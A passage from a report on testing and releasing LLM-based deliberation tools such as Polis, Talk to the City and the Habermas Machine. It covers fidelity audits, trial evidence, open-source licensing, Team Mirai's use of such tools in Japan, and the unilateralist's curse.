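At 150 tokens per comment, a context window of 8,000 tokens holds about 53 comments, so a consultation with 10,000 comments would need nearly 190 batches. If one person in each batch asked for a bus shelter, the model might classify the request as a minor point every time and miss that nearly 190 people had made it. A window of a million tokens holds over 6,000 comments, so the same consultation would need only two batches.

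A larger context window also helps prevent errors like the one about Katja Grace. The developer had split essays into blocks of a few thousand characters, which can separate a sentence from the heading that shows whose opinion it is. A lab can now send the model the whole essay instead.

If a lab gives a model all 10,000 comments and asks for a summary, the model may overlook some, and nobody can check how it weighed them. It is safer to use the large context window only to draft the topics, and to extract claims from one complete comment at a time. Ordinary code can then count the supporters and confirm that every quotation appears word for word in the original.

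Lower prices make a second check affordable. For every claim, the lab can give another model the full reply and ask whether the person who wrote it holds that view. At the rate in the bus example, 10,000 replies would produce 14,000 claims. If each check uses 200 tokens, checking them all would take 2.8 million tokens and cost $14 at the $5 per million assumed in the lab's budget. The second model should come from a different developer, because two versions of the same model are more likely to make the same mistake. Staff can then read the claims where the two models' results differ, along with a random sample of the rest.

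Newer models also make it easier for outsiders to check a lab's work. Gelauff, who did his study in his own time, used the AI coding agent Claude Code to help write and run the analysis. He recommends that conveners reanalyse their conversations after voting ends, and a council without a statistician could now try this with an agent's help. Someone would still need to know, for example, to exclude statements the moderators rejected, because the downloaded file includes the votes on them.

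Polis is adding LLMs. When its developers began in 2012, they avoided language processing because they thought it too unreliable for short texts. As a result, the software worked in Traditional Chinese without any changes. Polis 2.0 uses an LLM to write a report while the conversation is still running. According to slides by Wright, later additions include suggestions for moderators and help with writing statements. The votes and groups still work in any language, but the report's quality is limited by how well the model handles that language.

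Small and colleagues ranked the possible uses of LLMs in Polis from safest to most speculative. Sorting comments into topics came first, and predicting how people would vote on statements they had not seen came last. Prediction is tempting because most people vote on only a small share of the statements. In a Polis 2.0 study of Americans' views on AI, participants voted on an average of 77 of about 1,150 available statements, or roughly 7% (Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, *Polis 2.0*).

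Polis already fills in missing votes with averages, which are also guesses. But an average only makes a person look more typical than they are, while an LLM could attribute to them a strong opinion they have never held. A lab could reasonably use predictions to decide which statement to show someone next, because that person then casts the real vote, but it should not count the predictions as support.

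## Testing whether a tool is faithful and helps people deliberate

A lab needs separate evidence on whether its tool reports people's views faithfully, whether it improves their discussion, and whether they accept the result as fair. Ordinary code can confirm that every quotation in a report appears in somebody's reply, but the report may still omit the views of a fifth of a town's residents. Even an accurate report may not improve the discussion that follows, and the losing side may come out of a good discussion convinced that the tool's use was unfair to them.

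### Checking a report against the replies

A report can contain a claim that no reply supports, leave out a view that people expressed, or mention a view but make it look rarer than it was.

To find unsupported claims, a checker follows each claim in the report back to the replies, which the links in Talk to the City make fairly easy. The links don't help with omissions, because they only lead from claims the report includes, so the checker has to take a random sample of replies and look for each one in the report. To find out whether the report makes a view seem less common than it is, the checker compares the share of people in the sample who hold the view with the share the report gives.

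Checkers should read the replies before they see the tool's answers. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* describes a blind test of a British government tool, in which officials compared its output with analyses that people had made separately, and a live pilot, in which reviewers could see and amend its output. A live pilot shows how a tool works in an office, but it overstates accuracy if busy reviewers let doubtful answers stand. The department also looked for signs that the tool was less accurate for people with particular legally protected characteristics, which few small labs would think to check.

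### What measurements of AI summaries have found

Some of the largest tests on real consultations are of Consult, which the British government built to list the themes in a consultation and assign each response to them. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult's assignments matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' matched each other's. Think Digital Partners (2025) reported that in a review of the water industry with more than 50,000 responses, Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time. Sorting the responses took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the output.

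These figures are impressive, but agreement between people is an easy standard to meet, because a tool that always chooses the most common reading of a reply will agree with more reviewers than a careful person who notices something unusual. The 83% would also be too high if the analysts had already seen the tool's answers.

Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports an F1 score of 0.76 for a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found, and a perfect score is 1. The median review took 23 seconds. The errors barely affected the ranking of themes, but errors that cancel out among common themes can still remove a theme that only twelve people raised.

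*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines how well LLM summaries represent rarer opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five LLMs summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which then scored summaries by 18 LLMs on a scale from 0 to 1.

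Overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 across models, so the choice of model made little difference. Scores rose as the LLMs received more opinions, up to about 100, and levelled off after that. In a follow-up with 1,000 opinions per question, representation scores were lower for people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. The gap reached 0.08 on a question about tariffs, slightly more than the overall difference between the best and worst models, and was about 0.02 on an open question about AI.

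The researchers also used software to pick out replies with unusual content, and found gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When they picked replies at random instead, the gap almost disappeared, so the difference in group size does not explain it. Fewer than a tenth of the people in either minority group were also in the other, so a lab that looks for only one group will miss most of the other. Someone may feel alone while saying what many others say, or link tariffs to conversations about race without realising how rare that is.

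All 18 models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. The scores also depend on DeliberationJudge, whose ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's (1 would be perfect agreement). General-purpose LLMs did worse as judges, with correlations no higher than 0.4. These correlations are probably low partly because only one person gave each rating, which makes the human ratings noisy. Still, a lab should not ask an LLM whether a summary is fair and publish the answer. The narrower check suggested for Talk to the City, whether one reply supports one claim, is easier for a model to do and for a person to verify.

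### A worked audit

In this invented example, 2,000 residents reply to a consultation on evening buses. They first answer a closed question about whether they want later buses, so the auditors know each person's position without relying on the tool. The tool's report contains 40 claims. Two staff members each read the same 200 randomly chosen replies, write down the main point of each, and resolve any disagreements before they open the report.

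| Check | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the report that the replies support | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Sampled replies whose main point is in the report | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| The same, for residents who want later buses | 144 of 160 | 90% |
| The same, for residents who oppose them | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Opponents' share of the sample | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Opponents' share according to the report | 240 of 2,000 | 12% |

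The report omits the main point of about one opponent in three and makes the opposition look just over half its real size. Combining the 90% for supported claims and the 85% for coverage still gives it an F1 score of 0.87, which sounds good.

Chance is unlikely to explain either problem. The gap in coverage is 25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. The margin on the opponents' 20% share is between 5 and 6 points, so the report's 12% falls below the likely range. Reading 100 replies from each side would take the staff the same amount of work and reduce the margin on the coverage gap to about 11 points.

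A sample of this size can miss rare views. If 20 of the 2,000 residents mention that the bus stop is unsafe for wheelchair users, there is about a 12% chance that none of them is in the sample. The lab can add a second sample, made up of unusual replies chosen by software and replies from people who say that few others share their view. This second sample is deliberately unrepresentative, so the lab should leave it out of the percentages.

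The audit takes about 27 hours if each reader spends three minutes on each reply and each claim takes ten minutes. If the lab then changes the tool's instructions to fix the problem, it needs to draw a new sample, because the staff will have fitted the changes to the replies they already know.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) is probably the most thorough test of whether an AI system can help people deliberate. In this study, Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, which works like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes a text that everyone might accept. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

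Up to five people each write a short paragraph giving their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An LLM turns the paragraphs into 16 drafts of a group statement. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The system then runs a simulated election using the predicted rankings.

The researchers trained the second model on real rankings, which they broke down into pairs. It gives each draft a score for each person, and the difference between two scores determines how likely the person is to prefer one draft to the other:

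probability of preferring draft 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. Suppose two people rank three drafts A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. Draft B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one person ranked it first. A compromise can therefore beat two drafts that each please one side. If no draft beats all the others, the method compares chains of victories. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

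The system repeats this procedure to produce several winners, and the participants rank those themselves. They then write criticisms of the top statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, holds another simulated election, and returns the results for a final vote. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

### What the Habermas Machine trials found

The study had 5,734 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom. Most came from an online platform that pays people to take part in research. The main comparisons were as follows.

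| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's statements against those of a human mediator | 439 in 75 groups | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| Revised statements against first statements | 1,692 in 349 groups | Participants preferred the revised ones 64–68% of the time |
| Revisions that used the criticisms against revisions that ignored them | 245 in 50 groups | Groups ranked those that used them higher |
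| Agreement before and after using the machine | The same 1,692 | Rose by about 8 percentage points |
| Agreement before and after rating one another's opinions | 372 in 75 groups | No change |

The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and they could not revise their statements. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, although people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The result shows that the machine can do a hard writing task well, but it is weak evidence of how the machine compares with a professional mediator.

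Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. An average rise of 8 points is therefore equivalent to one person moving to the larger side in one of every five such groups. That effect is modest but useful for an hour's work on three questions. It may not depend on AI, because an exploratory analysis found that opinions also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

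The study did not compare the machine with people talking to each other. In the group that did not converge, members only read and rated each other's written opinions. It is therefore unclear whether the machine does better than an ordinary conversation of the same length.

The evidence on minorities is mixed. People in the minority made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and in a text analysis their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it, so a minority can be well represented in a statement and still lose members. If good arguments caused the shift, deliberation worked as intended, but conformity would produce the same numbers.

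The researchers then repeated the procedure with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises citizens' assemblies, had recruited to match the British population. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The team found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But every group used the machine, so nobody can separate its effect from the effect of thinking about the issue for an hour or seeing that week's news.

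These repetitions are reassuring, but the same team ran them all in one country in 2023. A replication by a lab with no stake in the system would add more than another experiment by its designers. The team has published its data and questions, which makes such a replication easier.

### Objections to the Habermas Machine

In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues that people who never interact are not deliberating. Trust and respect grow out of the friction that the machine removes, and the experiment measured neither. This objection is strong if the aim is to reconcile neighbours, but matters less if a committee only needs a text its members can sign.

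Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different problem in a letter to *Science*, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. Participants may have rated the process highly because they thought an algorithm was objective, without understanding the choices behind it, such as the voting method. A lab could test this by showing people the same statement labelled as written by either a human or an AI, then telling them which label was true.

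Philosophers also question the goal of consensus. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is sceptical about the kind of agreement such a machine produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe's reading is that Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design narrows politics and gives humans a secondary role. Tessler and colleagues had already argued that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account. But they trained the system to maximise endorsement, which rewards wording that nobody objects to.

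*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, discusses the risks of larger groups. A statement meant to please a thousand people may be short and bland, and it is hard to tell whether the system invented some of the opinions in it. The researchers suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, then combining the results. Residents could inspect every stage. But if one person at each table holds a particular view, all 100 tables might leave it out, even though a tenth of the residents hold it. The method needs a fidelity audit at every level, and the researchers say it still needs testing.

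### Trials of AI facilitators in live discussions

Unlike the Habermas Machine, which keeps participants apart, an AI facilitator joins a group's conversation. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and colleagues, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose the best city for a sporting event. Each member had only some of the facts, so the group could find the right answer only by pooling them. The researchers randomly assigned each group no facilitator, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or an LLM facilitator (GPT-4o).

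The LLM brought more of the facts into the discussion, mainly by drawing in the least active members. But neither the LLM nor the human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. This result is unusually good evidence because the task, unlike a consultation on housing, had a correct answer. It also shows why a lab shouldn't treat broader participation as proof of better decisions.

A more recent trial, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), found that an AI facilitator can alter a decision without anyone noticing. In groups of three, 879 people divided $7,200 of real money among charities, discussing each decision for five minutes. In the larger of two experiments, each of the 225 groups had one round without a facilitator, one with an LLM that mostly summarised, and one with an LLM that asked questions when the discussion seemed to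 be going wrong.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but the groups already agreed closely, so there was little room for an increase. Participants still preferred having a facilitator and often said that it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts showed no such change. People took an average of 14 turns per discussion with either facilitator and 15 without, and the split of turns among participants was about equally uneven in all three rounds.

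The facilitators also changed how the money was allocated. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues think this happened partly because the LLMs repeated unusual proposals, which made one person's suggestion sound like a serious option for the group. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the differences are too large to dismiss easily as chance. Any tool that summarises a meeting in progress could have the same effect. Participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitators influenced the outcome.

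An AI participant may be better suited to a narrower role, such as adding arguments that a group has not yet considered. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised trials of a bot that does this, *ArgumentBot*, in ten-minute discussions about AI in healthcare. The bot broadened the range of arguments, even when participants knew that it was an AI. A wider range is a sensible aim for deliberation and is easier to verify than wisdom, but the trials covered only one topic.

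Speaking for a minority is harder. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. In one condition, the junior could send a view privately to an AI, which reworded it and posted it as the AI's own. The seniors discounted the messages because they came from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored even though the AI had passed on their views. The sample was small, but a town that uses such a tool to protect tenants from an angry landlord could have the same problem. Anonymous comments might carry more weight if a human chair read them out.

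*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) similarly reports that in recent live studies, facilitation rarely improved consensus, yet people widely preferred it. It also warns that groups of LLMs playing human roles behave differently from real groups and tend not to capture how conflicts develop. A lab can use simulated residents to find software faults, but not to show that its tool helps people deliberate.

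### Whether people accept the result as fair

People who have used an AI mediator often like it, but residents decide whether to take part before trying one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans chosen to resemble the adult population. They gave each person descriptions of six tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, and randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to people.

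Respondents were less willing to join a discussion when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be worse. Both effects were fairly small, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations respectively (a standard deviation measures how much answers vary). Respondents were especially negative about AI summarising, structuring arguments and combining opinions, which are the main functions of an opinion map. They had no such objection to AI fact-checking.

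People who saw AI as beneficial showed little or no reluctance, while those who saw it as risky showed more than the average. Suppose a town invites 2,000 people from each group to a consultation, and 5% of the enthusiasts and 4% of the sceptics accept. The sceptics then make up 44% of the participants instead of half. That distortion is small if the consultation is about bus routes, but serious if it is about whether the council should use AI. Auditing the replies would not reveal the distortion, because the people who declined did not send any.

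In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people in one country what they would do. The respondents had not seen the tools working, and experience might reduce their reluctance. A lab can test what residents actually do by randomly sending them one of two truthful invitations. For example, one could say only that AI will sort the comments, and the other could add how staff will check its work. Detecting a small difference takes many letters. With 2,000 of each, chance could still explain the gap between response rates of 5% and 4%.

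Acceptance is also weak evidence of quality, because participants in the charity experiment trusted facilitators that were shifting their decisions. The most informative answers come from people who lost the argument, since they have the best reason to look for faults. A lab can ask them separately whether the report states their view correctly and whether the process was fair, since someone may reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

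### From paid volunteers to real disputes

These experiments measured their effects within minutes or hours. Someone who moves closer to a group statement during a session may move back after talking to a sceptical friend or relative. The Habermas Machine study measured opinions immediately before and after the session, and its three-week assembly did not test whether changes in opinion lasted for months. Parisi and colleagues suspect that some of the enthusiasm for AI facilitators reflects novelty.

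Most participants also had little at stake. A volunteer paid by the hour to discuss the voting age may find it easier to be gracious than a homeowner who expects a new road to lower the value of the house. The money for charity was real, but it was not the participants' own. In a real dispute, people also know one another, campaign groups supply their members with text, and some people will exaggerate their views to influence the summary. Participants who said they cared more about the outcome were more likely to want a facilitator, which is encouraging for contentious topics but is only a correlation.

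Government consultations have the opposite weakness. The people who replied to the disability benefits consultation had something at stake, but the evaluation tested how Consult sorted their replies, not whether anyone understood the other side better. A lab could measure understanding among people with a stake in the outcome by running a randomised trial during a live local dispute.

### A minimum test plan for a small lab

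The five-person lab in the earlier budget runs four consultations a year, each with 300 paid participants. It can do most of the necessary testing with the people it has already recruited.

| When | Test | Extra cost | Reason to stop or change the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first town uses the tool | Audit a past consultation | 27 hours of staff time | The report covers one side clearly less well than the other |
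| During each consultation | Let every group discuss one question with the tool and one without | Some staff time | Speaking becomes less equal, or decisions shift in one direction |
| Before publishing | Ask participants whether the report states their view correctly | A few hours | Many people on the losing side say no |
| Three months later | Repeat the main questions | $3,000, at $10 per person | The benefits have disappeared |

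For the discussions, the lab can form 60 groups of five and have each group discuss two questions, one with the tool and one with a plain list of the same comments. The list is a fair comparison because a town could easily provide one instead. The lab can decide at random which question each group discusses with the tool, and in which order. Comparing each group with itself accounts for some groups getting on better than others. With 60 groups, the lab would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations. If it instead gave the tool to only 30 of the groups and compared them with the other 30, the effect would have to be about twice as large for the same chance of detection. If each group tries both, pooling all four consultations would reduce the detectable effect to about 0.18 standard deviations.

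The lab should measure more than agreement. It can measure how many different arguments come up and how evenly people speak. It can also ask each person to write down the other side's best reason, and have someone from that side judge whether it is accurate. This directly tests whether people listened, and it works even when nobody changes their mind. The people judging the answers should not know which ones came from discussions that used the tool.

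Some people will not reply to the three-month survey. The lab should compare their earlier answers with everyone else's, because if dissatisfied people have dropped out, the remaining answers will look too favourable. At least one of the four consultations should concern a decision that residents are already fighting over.

The lab should write down its measures and its reasons for stopping before it sees any results, and publish the results even if they are disappointing. It should repeat the fidelity audit whenever it changes the model or the instructions. The discussion trial is slower, so it can wait for the next consultation.

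Testing need not take up much of the time that the lab is trying to gain. The first audit fits easily into the months that a public body takes to approve a new tool, and it gives officials something concrete to examine. The lab can release a tool for sorting comments on bus routes without waiting for the three-month survey, but an AI facilitator that takes part in a town's decisions should wait, because a five-point shift in a real budget is hard to reverse once the council has spent the money.

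## Releasing the code and living with copies

A lab whose tool has passed its tests must decide who gets the code and on what terms. It can reverse most of its other decisions, for example by replacing a model that summarises badly. But copies of published code stay on other people's computers, so a lab that regrets a release can stop updating the code but can't take it back.

### Ways to release a tool

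A lab can keep its code private and run the tool as a service, where towns upload their residents' comments and receive a report. The lab can charge for this, turn away a customer it distrusts, or withdraw the tool. However, residents have to trust the lab's account of how the software treats their comments, and every town loses the tool if the lab closes.

A lab that publishes its code under an open-source licence gives up most of this control. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0, lets anyone use the code for almost any purpose, including in a closed-source product. A copyleft licence allows use for the same purposes but requires anyone who shares a changed version to share its code on the same terms.

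Ordinary copyleft has a gap for web tools. A company that changes the code and runs it on its own server has not given anybody a copy, so it doesn't have to publish its changes. The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) closes this gap by requiring anyone who lets people use a changed version over a network to offer those people its source code.

The AGPL's requirement to share modified code applies mostly to organisations that let the public use their version. If a town adds a Welsh interface to an AGPL tool and invites residents to vote with it, the town must offer them its version of the code, which another Welsh town can then use. But a ministry that changes the same tool and runs it privately, on comments it already holds, doesn't have to show the code to anyone.

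With staged access, a lab opens the tool in steps. It might start with a few approved towns, then let researchers read the code, and publish it a year later. The lab can stop at any point before it publishes. Another option is to publish the code immediately and also run a hosted version for people who can't install it.

| Release option | Who can inspect the code | Who can reuse it | How the lab can earn money | What the lab still controls |
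|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The lab and any auditors it admits | Nobody | Fees for use | Who uses the tool, and for how long |
| Permissive licence | Anyone, though others can hide their changes | Anyone, even in closed products | Support and training | Its own future versions |
| Copyleft licence | Anyone, including most changes that others share | Anyone who shares changed versions on the same terms | Support, and paid exceptions if it owns all the code | Its own future versions |
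| Staged access | Approved people first, everyone later | Approved people first, everyone later | Fees during the early stages | Nearly everything until publication |
| Open code with a hosted version | Anyone | Anyone, under the licence | Hosting fees and support | Who uses the hosted version |

An open-source licence cannot exclude particular people or purposes. A lab could write its own licence that forbids surveillance, but to enforce it, the lab would have to discover the violation and sue, perhaps in the courts of the very government that broke the licence.

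Publishing code also doesn't mean that anybody reads it. The bug in how Polis chose statements lasted for more than a year, although the code was public the whole time. Gelauff found it too late to help anyone who had run a consultation in the meantime. And residents can't easily confirm that a server is running the published version. For an important consultation, a lab should pay an outsider to check both the code and the server.

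### The licences of three existing tools

Polis is licensed under version 3 of the AGPL. *Open Source*, by the non-profit Computational Democracy Project, argues that citizens should be able to audit the statistical systems that combine their voices, and predicts that "transparency will make or break trust". The project's entry in the register of digital public goods lists the same licence. The register's approval of Polis expires on 19 January 2027, a year after the last review, so the project has to submit the software for outside review regularly to stay listed.

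The older Talk to the City code is also under the AGPL, according to the AI Objectives Institute's GitHub account. The institute describes the current version as open source too, and offers a hosted version. But the current version is a separate codebase and may have different terms, so developers should read its licence file before building on it.

Sensemaker is Jigsaw's tool for sorting and summarising large online conversations. In its introduction to the code, Jigsaw invites developers to use parts of it in their own projects but does not name a licence. It says only that Google's terms apply to anyone who uses Google's models through the tool. A lab should find the licence that covers the files it wants to copy, or get written permission, because being able to read code does not give anyone the right to copy it.

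The choice of licence also affects which tools can share code. deliberAIde released *polis-cli* (2026), a program for controlling Polis with typed commands, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence so that Polis can easily adopt the code. Developers can put permissive code into a copyleft project but cannot release copyleft code under a permissive licence. A lab might therefore choose copyleft for its main tool, to stop a company from selling an improved version while keeping the code secret, and a permissive licence for small connectors that it wants everyone to adopt.

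### How Talk to the City reached Japan

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, introduced Talk to the City at a United Nations internet conference in Kyoto in October 2023. In May 2024, Japanese users tried it on public comments that the Agency for Cultural Affairs had collected about AI and copyright. nishio, who worked on the Japanese adaptation, says Nippon TV used the tool in an election programme that put live questions to incumbent politicians.

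nishio's list of uses includes the July 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. One of the candidates was Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old software engineer with no party behind him. He came fifth of 56, with more than 150,000 votes.

nishio (2024), in *TTTC commentary manuscript*, describes the adaptation in notes dated two days after the vote. The volunteers chose the version of the tool that draws a scatter map. They had trouble with versions of the Python programming language, especially on Windows, and with storing the sample data. GitHub charged for publishing a page from a private project, so they used another company's free one-month trial to show drafts to each other.

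The software could already display several languages but apparently could not start in Japanese, and the volunteers worried that visitors would leave if they saw English first. They considered accepting comments in every language and translating them all, but decided against it because of the cost and the risk of translation errors. Instead, they wrote the Japanese text directly into the code and published the result because the AGPL required it.

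The volunteers did not need the institute to plan or fund a Japanese version. If the service had been closed, they would have had to persuade a small American lab that Japan was worth the effort. Releasing the code therefore saved time, though nobody has measured how much, and a determined group might have built something similar from scratch.

The tool's effect on Anno's campaign is much less clear, and there is no good evidence that an opinion map won him votes. nishio lists the election without saying what the software did there. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes the campaign at length but doesn't mention Talk to the City. It concentrates on an AI avatar that answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream, and on the manifesto, which Anno posted on GitHub so that anyone could propose changes. He accepted 87 of them in 2024, some of them only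 technical.

### From Anno's campaign to Team Mirai

After the election, Anno founded Digital Democracy 2030, a philanthropically funded project that makes politically neutral open-source tools. In May 2025, he and others from his campaign founded a party, Team Mirai ("Team Future").

| Election | Result for Anno or his party |
|---|---|
| Governor of Tokyo, July 2024 | Fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes |
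| Upper house, July 2025 | One seat, for Anno, with more than 1.5 million votes nationally |
| Lower house, February 2026 | 11 seats, with nearly 4 million votes |

Team Mirai has built several tools, including an AI interviewer that asks people about policy and Gikai, an app that explains bills before parliament. It also made Action Board, which awards supporters points for putting up posters or sharing the party's messages. Anno calls Team Mirai a "utility party" that provides software for the whole political system, and the party publishes the code of many of its tools. According to Schneier and Sanders, a rival, the Democratic Party for the People, has launched its own Action Board.

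Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party has also agreed to start using Gikai and Marumie, a tool that displays a party's finances (*Team Mirai and Democracy*, 2026). Open code makes such an agreement easier to accept, because a party can run its own copy instead of trusting a competitor with its data. But this is Anno's account of an agreement, given just after he won an election, so it is not yet evidence that the ruling party uses the tools.

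Open code explains much less of Team Mirai's vote. The party would have had the same interviewer and Action Board if it had kept the code secret, and few voters choose a party because of its software licence. Team Mirai also differed from the major parties on the sales tax, the main issue of the 2026 election. They promised to cut it, while Team Mirai wanted to keep it and help families through a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. Its support came largely from young, urban voters, and the proportional system turned votes scattered across the country into seats.

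Money also helped. The party spent ¥186 million in 2025, including ¥41 million (22%) on online advertising, according to 日本時事新聞's *チームみらい本部、初の収支報告で支出1億8619万円 ネット広告に4096万円* (2026). Public funding of about $1 million for its single upper-house seat allowed Anno to start hiring engineers, and the 2026 result raised that funding to about $5 million.

In October 2026 Team Mirai still had 12 lawmakers' offices, all of which had set goals for the quarter, according to 日本時事新聞's *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開 10〜12月期の77項目、「達成」4件・「順調」44件* (2026). On 28 October Anno said the party opposed a plan to remove 31 proportional seats from the lower house, according to J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026). He welcomed the plan's aim of matching seats more closely to votes, but argued that cutting only proportional seats would make it harder for newcomers and new parties. The Democratic Party for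 the People had adopted Team Mirai's software but was still one of the three parties behind the plan.

### When one lab is enough

The Japanese volunteers could act without anyone's approval, and so could someone with worse intentions or worse judgement. Sandberg explains this danger through the unilateralist's curse, which he developed with Nick Bostrom and Thomas Douglas. It arises when several people can each take an action alone and the consequences affect everyone. Even if they all mean well and want the same things, they will judge the action differently, and if it is harmful, the most mistaken person may go ahead.

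Suppose ten labs have each built a tool that would do more harm than good if anyone released it. Each lab considers the question carefully and has only a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%

With fifty labs it is 92%. None of the labs has to be reckless for this to happen.

Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps a good project. Suppose a useful tool needs one funder, and each of 20 funders has a 10% chance of seeing its value. The chance that at least one will pay for it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Diversity among funders matters because this calculation assumes that they judge independently. If they share advisers and behave like five separate funders, the chance falls to 41%.

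For the harmful case, Sandberg proposes that people coordinate, or at least pool what they know. If the ten labs agreed to publish only when most of them were in favour, the harmful tool would almost certainly stay private. But if the 20 funders followed the same rule, the useful tool would almost certainly go unfunded. It therefore makes sense to let funders act alone and to require more agreement before code becomes public, since a bad release is permanent, whereas a bad grant wastes money.

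A small lab can do this without a formal treaty. It can ask four outsiders who have no stake in the project for separate written opinions, and decide in advance to wait if most of them object. It should also ask other labs whether they have built something similar and kept it private, since others may have had the same idea and chosen not to publish it.

One willing funder or builder is enough to create a tool, but adoption often needs the agreement of many people, because a council's lawyers, managers and elected members may each be able to block it.

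### Whether open release favours the right people

Supporters of open code can argue that releasing it is a form of differential technology development, because volunteers who could never have built the tool gain more from it than a wealthy government that can already hire engineers. Running such a tool can also be affordable for volunteers. Jigsaw said in April 2025 that analysing a conversation of about 1,000 statements with Sensemaker cost under $1.

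Open code also lets a town show its critics exactly how the software counts their objections, which may win it some trust. This helps only honest users, because an agency that analyses people's views in secret has no use for that trust.

The opposing argument is that someone with ample resources who wants to misuse the tool gets the same code and can start sooner. According to the installation instructions in GainForest's copy of Talk to the City, the user must set up Google Cloud storage, a Firebase project, a Redis database and three servers, and supply a paid key for a model. An experienced engineer might finish in an afternoon, but a town clerk, the kind of user the lab wants to help, would probably give up.

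Whether a release does more good than harm depends largely on how long the misuser would have needed without the code. In the invented calculation used earlier to choose a tool, good use produced 2 units of benefit a month and misuse produced 1.2 units of harm. Suppose a release brings good use forward by nine months, for a benefit of 18 units. If a hostile ministry could have built its own version in two months, the release adds two months of misuse, or 2.4 units of harm, and the net gain is 15.6 units. The release does more harm than good if the ministry would otherwise have waited more than 15 months. At 18 months, for example, the harm is 21.6 units.

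AI coding agents have probably strengthened the case for releasing code. A ministry can use them to rebuild a simple opinion map quickly, so withholding the code delays the ministry less than it once did. They also help towns install tools that would previously have been too difficult for them. This reasoning doesn't apply to material that agents can't reproduce, such as a collection of real comments linked to names.

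A lab can improve the balance by making the tool easy for ordinary public bodies to use. With a hosted version, they don't have to install anything, and the lab can refuse to run it for a customer it distrusts. The ministry can still take the code, but it must then host and repair the tool itself. If the outsiders disagree, staged access gives towns time to prepare before everybody gets the code. The lab can permanently keep an unusually dangerous feature in the hosted version only, although residents then can't inspect it.

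### Open-source duties for subsidised computing

Governments could also encourage open release by attaching open-source duties to subsidised computing power. A public supercomputing centre would give a lab free or cheap processing on condition that it publishes the resulting software under an open licence. Taxpayers could then use software they helped pay for, and a company could not take the subsidy and keep the benefits to itself.

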